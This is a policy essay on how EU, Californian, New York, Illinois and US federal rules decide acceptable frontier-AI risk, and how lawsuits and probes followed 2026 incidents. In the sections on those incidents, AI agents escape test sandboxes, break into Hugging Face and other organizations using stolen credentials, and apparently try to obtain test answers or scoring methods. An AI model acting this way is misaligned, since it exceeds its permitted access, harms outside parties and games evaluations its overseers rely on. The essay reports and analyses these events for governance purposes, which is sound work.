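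Anthropic writes that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers. Those third parties would decide which companies must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough.

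## The EU Code of Practice: companies write their own acceptance criteria

The European Union already has a third party with legal power over frontier developers. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, and the European Commission enforces this requirement through its AI Office. In the Act, systemic risk means the risk that the most capable general-purpose models will cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model is presumed to carry this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

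Article 55 does not state how far a company must reduce the risk. Companies may follow a code of practice to show that they comply, and the AI Office's *Code of Practice* was finalized on July 10, 2025. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, with several rounds of comments from companies and civil society. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to companies that have models with systemic risk, and the drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15 of them. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

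The legislature left the standard for acceptable risk to the Code. The Code leaves most of that standard to companies by requiring each signatory to write a safety framework that includes its own criteria.

### From a test score to a decision

A signatory first lists the systemic risks from its model. Every list must include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company defines "systemic risk tiers", which are mainly capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached, so that the company always has a next limit to watch for. The company must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier that its models have reached so far.

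The company must then explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and justify why using them this way keeps the risks acceptable. This requires an argument connecting the tiers to the harm, which many company frameworks lack. But the Code doesn't define "acceptable", so the company chooses both the criteria and the standard they have to meet.

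Koessler and colleagues had proposed deriving capability thresholds from a risk limit, preferably one set by regulators. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the chapter. The final text follows this proposal only partly. It requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they may express the result as a single word such as "moderate" and do not have to base their tiers on it.

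A signatory has to add a safety margin when it applies its criteria, but the size of the margin only has to be "appropriate". The margin must allow for abilities the model gains after testing, tests that fail to draw out its full ability, and safeguards that people get around.

Two companies could follow all of this and treat the same model differently. Suppose each has the invented virus model, which without filters helps novices complete 60% of the steps. Both add a margin of 10 percentage points, which brings the score to 70%. Company A requires filters at 75%, so it can release the model without them. Company B requires filters at 65% and has a further tier at 85%, so it has to add filters or hold the model back. Both companies have measurable tiers, a margin and a tier that the model has not reached. The AI Office could question A's justification, but the Code contains no figure that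 would show A to be wrong.

A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, it must reduce them to an acceptable level before continuing. It must add safeguards, repeat the assessment and, "as necessary", restrict, withdraw or recall the model. As written, this is stricter than Anthropic's current policy, because it makes no exception for a company with a careless rival close behind. However, the commitment does not clearly stop a company from including marginal risk in its own criteria, which would let it take the rival into account.

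| Step | What the Code fixes | What the signatory chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Measurable, mainly about capabilities, at least one not yet reached | What to measure and where to set the levels |
| Justification | Must cover each systemic risk and the overall risk | How much risk is acceptable and how to add risks up |
| Safety margin | Must allow for poor tests, new abilities and failing safeguards | Its size |
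| Decision | No going ahead while the risk is unacceptable | How much say outsiders have |
| Response | Reduce the risk and assess it again | Which restrictions are necessary |

METR (2025) published a template framework, based mainly on the Code, that combines example wording with placeholders for companies to fill in.

The Code is more demanding about evidence. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report with a detailed justification for accepting the risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The office gets the report without redactions, except those required by national security law, while the public may see only a summary. The report must also describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and the company must update the report if one of them occurs. The AI Office can therefore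 check whether any of these conditions has been met, even though the company wrote them.

### Who signed

The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta had refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on risk acceptance. It objected that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached. xAI may have agreed to the rules on risk acceptance because a company that sets its own criteria gives up little by signing.

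A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by Article 55 and must show the Commission that it has another adequate way of complying. It avoids the Code's detailed commitments but loses a ready-made way to demonstrate compliance.

### The same word for high-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. Article 9 requires that their residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who judges it. In practice, the provider usually makes the first judgement, with help from technical standards.

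Article 9, unlike Article 55, sets the order in which a provider must address risks. The provider must first eliminate or reduce them through design "as far as technically feasible", then control those that remain, and then inform the system's users and, where appropriate, train them. Scholars disagree about how much this requires.

In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino (2023) argued that the requirement in the Commission's original draft for providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" is unworkable if read narrowly. A provider can nearly always reduce risk a little more by spending more money or making the product less useful, so a literal reading gives no point at which to stop. They preferred the European Parliament's draft, under which the residual risk had to be "reasonably" judged acceptable. In their view, a reasonable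 judgement weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of preventing it and the benefits of the system, much as courts do in negligence cases. They also wanted detailed guidance from regulators and a say for the people affected, because a company has no special authority to decide what risks others should bear.

In the final Act, legislators dropped "reasonably" and replaced "possible" with "technically feasible". Someone who reads the new phrase strictly could insist on any safeguard engineers can build, whatever its cost. Someone who emphasizes "acceptable" could reply that the provider may stop once the remaining risk is tolerable. The British ALARP rule on grossly disproportionate costs would settle this argument, but Article 9 has no equivalent.

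In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that EU legislators conflated "trustworthy" with "of acceptable risk". Experts may find a risk acceptable while the public has good reasons not to trust the system or the body that approved it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would address part of this by involving affected people. But if people distrust the institution, a better rule for weighing costs may not help much.

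For frontier models, the reasonableness approach seems the more usable of these readings, since nobody can show that a general-purpose model is as safe as technology permits. It still needs someone other than the developer to judge what is reasonable in disputed cases. Courts do this for negligence, but usually after an injury and with many earlier cases to draw on.

### Counting harm to rights

The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, whether to fundamental rights or through injury, although rights violations are often hard to count.

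Suppose a government is choosing between two AI systems for screening benefit claims. One rejects 100 valid claims a year at random. The other rejects 60, all from members of one ethnic minority. Counting errors favours the second system, but using it may well be illegal discrimination. An analyst could give each discriminatory rejection extra weight, and any weight above about 1.67 (100/60) would reverse the result. But neither the Act nor the Code specifies a weight, so the analyst would probably choose a number to match a conclusion she had already reached on legal grounds.

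European law normally handles such cases differently. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, any limit on a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (Smuha et al., 2021) criticized the draft AI Act for failing to reflect the special status of fundamental rights. It argued that a company can't justify violating one person's rights merely by showing that the total harm is small. Proportionality does involve weighing, but a court weighs the reasons for a particular interference and must explain its decision.

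For risks other than the four mandatory ones, the Code lets signatories use other acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It also allows any risk estimate to be qualitative. This is sensible, since a false number for discrimination would be worse than a description in words. But it also means that the risks least suited to measurement get the loosest criteria. Signatories must then combine these risks with the risk of a bioweapon to judge whether the "overall" risk is acceptable, and the Code gives no method for doing so.

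### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the year in between as time for companies to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards. The Commission can now demand documents, test models, require safeguards, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

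The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, and for pay high enough to compete for technical experts. Staffing matters more under this Code than it would under a numerical limit, because officials have to understand each company's argument before they can dispute it.

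The first major cases arose from incidents over the summer in which AI agents left their test environments. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which it found insufficient. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Office then sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

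The Commission had also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier incident, in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software library service (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). It is much easier to show that a company failed to file a report than to show that a risk is unacceptable.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that officials had sent requests and were assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organizations based in the EU.

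### Whether the Act reaches a model in testing

The companies' best defence may be that the Act did not apply. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" excludes this work and that its drafters never foresaw rogue agents escaping from tests. A Commission official replied that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the exchange, reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

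The Commission has several arguments for a broad reading. Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission counts a model's lifecycle from its large pre-training run, and the duties apply throughout that lifecycle. The lifecycle argument is more persuasive for a model that later reaches the market than for one that never does, because a rule about when duties begin does not establish that they apply to such a model at all.

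That difference matters for OpenAI. According to its technical report, the model with the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that it used only internally. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that such models may still fall under the Act. The Commission's guidelines treat some internal use as equivalent to placing a model on the market. According to the law firm Weil, purely internal use is generally outside the Act only if it is not essential to providing a product or service and does not affect people's rights. An internal model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial models could arguably fail the first condition. A break-in that exposes personal data could fail the second, although the company's lawyers would argue that an accident is not a "use".

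The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which hardly describes an unintended escape.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built on concepts such as "placing on the market". Its drafters assumed that a product does its harm after somebody sells it, which helps explain why both readings are plausible. The official's position covers the actual breaches. But if the Act applies only after an escape, the Commission cannot require better containment beforehand, yet it might fine a company afterwards for having contained its model badly. If Scannell is right, the Commission cannot impose even that fine, and a signatory's promise not to continue *developing* a model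 with unacceptable risk may have little legal force. Following the Code is a way of meeting duties under the Act, and it probably cannot create duties where the Act does not apply.

The exemption may also affect future incident reports. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that later incidents may not be.

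### Judging a company by its own criterion

If the Act does apply, the Commission could first check whether a company followed its own framework. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their commitments under the Code, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents. A company that set a tier, reached it and ignored it would have little defence. The weakness of this approach is that it is hardest on companies that made precise promises, because a vague framework gives the Commission less to enforce. The requirement for measurable tiers limits how vague a framework can be.

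The Commission could also judge the quality of a company's reasoning by comparing its tests, margins and justifications with those of its rivals, since the Code repeatedly requires "state-of-the-art" methods. SaferAI's grading of company frameworks suggests that this could be a demanding standard, because most companies fell far short of the best existing practices. The comparison would not reveal a failing that all the companies share, unless the Commission also counted good practice in research or other industries as the state of the art.

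Third, the Commission could reject the company's criterion. Under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Under Article 93, the Commission can require safeguards if its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. So a company cannot make a dangerous model lawful by defining its risk as acceptable. But the Commission would have to explain why the risk was too high, and the company could challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice by arguing that nobody had told it the limit in advance.

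That complaint has some merit, but courts in negligence cases also decide what reasonable care required without first publishing a number. This kind of judgement suits the agent incidents fairly well, because officials can ask what containment would have cost, how likely an escape looked at the time and what comparable laboratories were doing. They would find it much harder to judge the acceptable chance of a pandemic this way, because there are no earlier cases and they cannot wait for one.

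Pandit also warned that a company may simply say it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He wants regulators to specify in advance which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting a model's internet access until its maker solves the safety problem. An inspector could verify such a cutoff without anyone first agreeing how much risk is acceptable.

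## US state laws: from banning unreasonable risk to requiring disclosure

California nearly adopted the sort of reasonableness test that some scholars wanted for the EU's AI Act. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have banned the release of very large models posing an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which lets companies decide how much risk to accept but requires them to publish how they assess it.

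California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million. A developer could not release such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or "materially enable" a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that committed what would be a crime with little human oversight. The bill therefore set a threshold for severity, at least in dollars, but none for probability.

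### How a court would have read "unreasonable risk"

The attorney general could have sued a developer, and a court would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable. No official would have approved models before release. The attorney general could have asked for an order to stop a violation, but won fines only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

*SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which defends the bill, calls unreasonable risk "an extremely common legal standard" and defines it as a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. This definition is circular, but courts have made the standard more specific over many decades of negligence cases. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula under which a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by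 the resulting loss.

Take the invented virus model again, with its 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of an outbreak that kills 1,000 people. If a court valued each life at $10 million, the expected loss would be:

1/20,000 × 1,000 × $10 million = $500,000 a year.

Another filter that halved the risk would avert $250,000 of expected harm a year. Reasonable care would require that filter if it cost $100,000 a year, but not if it cost $2 million. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, and the formula applies to only one precaution at a time. To decide whether the remaining risk was unreasonable, a court would also have had to weigh it against the model's benefits, and the bill gave no rule for doing so.

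The bill listed four factors for a court to consider, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's written safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated its risks. A judge can assess all four without estimating the chance of a pandemic. A developer that matched its rivals and kept good records would probably have been fairly safe in court, however risky its model actually was.

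### What opponents found unclear

Opponents included Nancy Pelosi and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who wrote that the bill would harm California's "budding AI ecosystem" (Fortune, 2024). Critics also complained that developers could not tell in advance what would count as compliance, because methods for testing such risks were still immature. The bill's wording gave this complaint some support, since it did not put a number on "mass casualties" and extended critical harm to "other grave harms" of comparable severity.

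People also disagreed about how the bill treated public information. It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, which made the bill's test one of marginal risk. On one reading discussed in *My takes on SB 1047*, a developer could be liable if its model repeated public information that an ordinary person wouldn't know. On the opposing reading, the exclusion covered anything an ordinary person could find, even with the help of smaller AI models, so a developer would be liable only if its large model did something close to original research. If all the virus model's advice came from published papers, its developer could be liable on the first reading but not on the second.

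Supporters replied that developers already owed the public reasonable care under ordinary tort law. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* called reasonable care the default standard in common law and noted that developers would not have to prove anything or prevent every harm. That is right about the law, but AI developers have almost no earlier cases to show them what reasonable care means, while drivers and doctors have thousands, so the first few defendants would have borne the expense of finding out in court.

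Newsom vetoed the bill for other reasons, and his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) never mentions "unreasonable risk". He objected that the bill chose models by their cost and computing power, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialized models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

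Senator Wiener responded in a statement from his office that companies' voluntary commitments are unenforceable and that the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions from US policymakers.

### The evidence dilemma and SB 53

Newsom's two demands run into the evidence dilemma, because proof of a catastrophic risk may arrive only with the catastrophe. A legislature that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, but if it waits, a sudden leap in capabilities may, as the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee put it in 2025, have made mitigation impossible.

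After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts whose leaders included Li. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed a principle of "trust but verify". According to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the group's near-term priorities were transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. This approach avoided the dilemma because the state would first require companies to produce evidence, then use it to decide whether stricter rules were necessary. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto, and most of it took effect on January 1, 2026.

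SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
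- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This definition is more precise than "mass casualties", but a developer still can't tell from the word "material" whether a 1 in 20,000 chance counts. The vagueness matters less than it would have under SB 1047, because a catastrophic risk does not make a release illegal, and the definition mainly determines what companies have to write about.

Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and decides whether those safeguards are adequate. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services non-public summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

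| What the company does | Violation of SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Publishes no framework | Yes |
| Publishes a framework that tolerates a high risk | No |
| Ignores its own framework | Yes |
| Loosens its framework | No, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days |
| Misleads the public about catastrophic risk | Yes, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith |
| Releases a model it honestly describes as dangerous | Not in itself |
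| Fails to report a critical safety incident within 15 days | Yes |
| Fails to report a loss of control that injures nobody | Usually not |

The developer of the virus model could therefore release it with a 1 in 20,000 risk of an outbreak, or even 1 in 200, as long as the developer's framework allowed that risk and the developer did not mislead anyone.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that late amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, and cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* adds that the attorney general lost the power to update the law's definitions by regulation, and that the Department of Technology can only recommend changes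 to the legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

Lobbying may well explain the size of the fine, but there is also a serious argument for requiring disclosure. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, present SB 53 as a blueprint for transparency rules that generate evidence. A legislature that knows little about a technology has good reason to gather information before it prohibits anything. The law's success then depends on whether the state learns what it needs to know.

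### New York, Illinois and the auditor's problem

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban much like SB 1047's. It prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only with amendments that removed the ban and replaced most of the bill's text with rules modelled on SB 53.

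The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both states considered banning unreasonable risk but ended up requiring disclosure.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. This is an improvement on SB 53, under which the public mostly has to take a company's word that it follows its framework. But an auditor who checks a company against its own framework can certify only that the company did what it said it would do, whereas a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules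 that somebody else wrote.

The value of an audit depends on how specific the company's framework is. Suppose one company promises to have professional testers attack its filters for at least 40 hours before each release, and to withhold the model if they get through sooner. An auditor can check the testers' records and determine whether the company kept its promise. If another company promises only "robust testing" and "appropriate safeguards", the auditor could approve almost anything, or could privately decide what "robust" means and so set the standard for the client paying for the audit. Even in the first case, a clean audit would not show that 40 hours was enough.

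SB 1047 addressed part of this problem. It required protocols to state objective requirements in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. It also had auditors check compliance with the bill's own duties, including reasonable care. An auditor could therefore have reported that a company fully followed its protocol but that the protocol itself fell short of reasonable care.

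Companies can also change the document between audits, much as Anthropic revised its research threshold shortly before reporting on that risk. An auditor can record such a change and the reasons for it, but can't object to it without a standard other than the document itself.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models inside a sandbox, an environment that was supposed to cut them off from the internet. OpenAI had removed or left out the safeguards it builds into its public products. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks with little human direction, and hundreds of them got out of the sandbox.

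OpenAI's AI agents then attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into the servers. METR investigated that August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted the answers to a cybersecurity test, but METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored it.

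The damage was small compared with any harm in SB 53's definition of catastrophe. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the agents accessed five customer datasets and that Hugging Face found no effect on other models or applications that its customers use. More worryingly, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

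The incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily, according to Politico reporting cited by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which the theft of a dataset does not. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if its behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

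*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener, who wrote both bills, considers the gap a mistake. SB 1047 would have done better because it required reasonable precautions from the start of training, and its duty to report incidents within 72 hours covered models that acted on their own initiative in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Its ban on unreasonable risk would not have helped, because it did not apply to "reasonable evaluation" of a model.

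A month after the attack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53 in 2025, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass an outside party's security and expose confidential information. That description closely fits what OpenAI's own agents had done, but it would not cover an escaped model that did other kinds of damage.

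### What SB 53 produced in its first year

A law meant to produce evidence thus did not produce a report on the year's best-known AI incident. Investigators later learned much more by other means. According to the state's later complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to them more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, 27 of which it had publicly disclosed.

SB 53 has been more useful for comparing companies' promises with their actions. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports this as a possible violation, whereas before 2026 such a lapse would mainly have embarrassed the company.

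The fullest study of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify*, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call the law "a critical first step" and say it should not be the last. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They also consider some basic questions unsettled, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework has to be and how officials should sort incident reports.

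The Carnegie study is a guide to carrying out the law and does not measure whether the law has made anyone safer. One of its writers now works at Anthropic, another works at the state office that receives the incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Their jobs give them unusual knowledge of how the system works, and perhaps some reason to prefer repairing it to replacing it.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, also calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point", because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The debate has now moved on to what should come after transparency. On November 18, 2026, Newsom's office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even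 stronger* (2026). Two months earlier, 25 attorneys general, including California's Rob Bonta, had asked Congress for mandatory federal oversight of safety testing that would leave states free to adopt stricter laws.

### A standard set after the harm

On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco without waiting for new standards, relying on two much older laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI developed advanced models without the safeguards "necessary to adequately protect the public". It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models could hack and behaved unpredictably but still tested them in a flawed environment. It also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding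 weeks that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

A court can decide part of the case without judging what level of risk is acceptable. OpenAI told the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, and the court can compare those statements with the records. As with frameworks under the EU Code, a company that promised less would be accountable for less.

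The nuisance claim goes further. California courts decide whether a defendant has interfered with a public right in a way that is both substantial and unreasonable by weighing the gravity of the harm against the usefulness of the conduct. A judge may therefore have to decide what level of risk from AI testing is unreasonable, two years after Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required courts to answer a very similar question. California Attorney General Bonta sums up the law in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) as "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place," which would leave the court to decide which safeguards are proper.

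It has more information than a regulator would have had in June. It can ask how soon a competent monitor would have noticed the escape and which warnings OpenAI had already received. The danger is hindsight bias, because nearly any accident looks foreseeable to people who know it happened.

OpenAI's point about other labs would help it somewhat, since common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but it is not a complete defence. In the *T. J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about two tugboats, Hand held the tugs' owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. The same reasoning could apply to AI labs if they all tested dangerous models in insecure sandboxes.

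The fines alone would hardly change OpenAI's behaviour. The state seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

Counting each misled customer as a separate violation would produce a far larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and, more importantly for other developers, wants a court to order it to change its practices. Such an order, or a settlement, could specify isolation and monitoring in detail. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by a coalition of attorneys general over social media's effects on children for $17 billion. It also accepted default daily time limits, a block on overnight use and an independent auditor, without a legislature first having to define a safe amount of social media use.

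However, making rules through lawsuits is slow and uneven. A trial court's ruling binds only the parties, and another judge could see the next case differently. Courts also can't act until someone brings a case over harm, or at least a clear threat of it. The Hugging Face attack was serious enough to sue over, but still mild enough to learn from. A company that contributed to a pandemic could not pay for the damage, and by the time a court determined exactly how the company had been negligent, it would be too late for the victims.

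In November 2026, four nonprofits asked a court to act before that point, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies themselves assign "intolerably high odds" to disaster. It cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a risk of about 25% that the future of AI will go "really, really badly".

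Few people would call a 25% chance of catastrophe reasonable, but Amodei's figure concerns AI as a whole. The judge would be ruling on five companies, each of which can argue that the others would carry on without it. Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits must also show that they have already lost money or property, because this law requires it of private plaintiffs.

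## The White House review of new models under an unpublished standard

California's lawsuits leave judges to decide how much AI risk is unreasonable. Since June 2026 the Trump administration has made similar decisions about individual models, at first without written rules and then under rules it has not published.

The administration's interest began in April, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. Officials drafted an executive order that would give the government such models 90 days early. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for May 21 over concerns that the order could hurt American competitiveness. It then cut the period to 30 days, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. President Trump signed the order privately on June 2.

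### Executive Order 14409

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) tells several agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how well AI models can hack, and to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

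The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get the model early so they can make critical infrastructure more secure, presumably by finding flaws before criminals have the same tool.

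The order adds that nothing in this part authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so developers are formally free to ignore the process.

The classified threshold determines which models officials examine, but the order has no test for what they must find before a model can go ahead. Suppose the benchmark has 100 hacking tasks and the threshold is 60. A model that solves 70 is covered, and officials spend a month studying it, but they have no rule for deciding whether the model is too dangerous or which safeguards would make it acceptable. The hypothetical virus model from earlier sections would not reach the threshold if it were bad at hacking.

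NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more favourable. It argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities, and that the benchmark is a sturdier basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order. This seems right as far as measurement goes, and a future regulator could keep the benchmark and add the missing rule.

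### What outsiders know of the framework

On August 4 officials went through the framework with companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House had finalized the framework in August but had still not released it. Most of the public details come from Axios' *Scoop*, which relied on people briefed on the meetings.

| Question | What is publicly known |
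|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| How do officials measure danger? | Classified benchmarks for hacking; nothing known for other dangers |
| Who carries out the review? | Various administration officials, with no single office in charge |
| How do they protect the model? | High-security storage, limited staff access and detailed access logs |
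| What must a model achieve to pass? | Nothing |
| Can a developer enforce the rules in court? | The order creates no enforceable rights |

According to Axios, the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Read literally, the first term would mean that a model no longer qualified for review as soon as rivals released better ones, even if it could still break into the same systems. The second term could cover much more than hacking, in which case the virus model might be included after all, but its developer would have no way of knowing.

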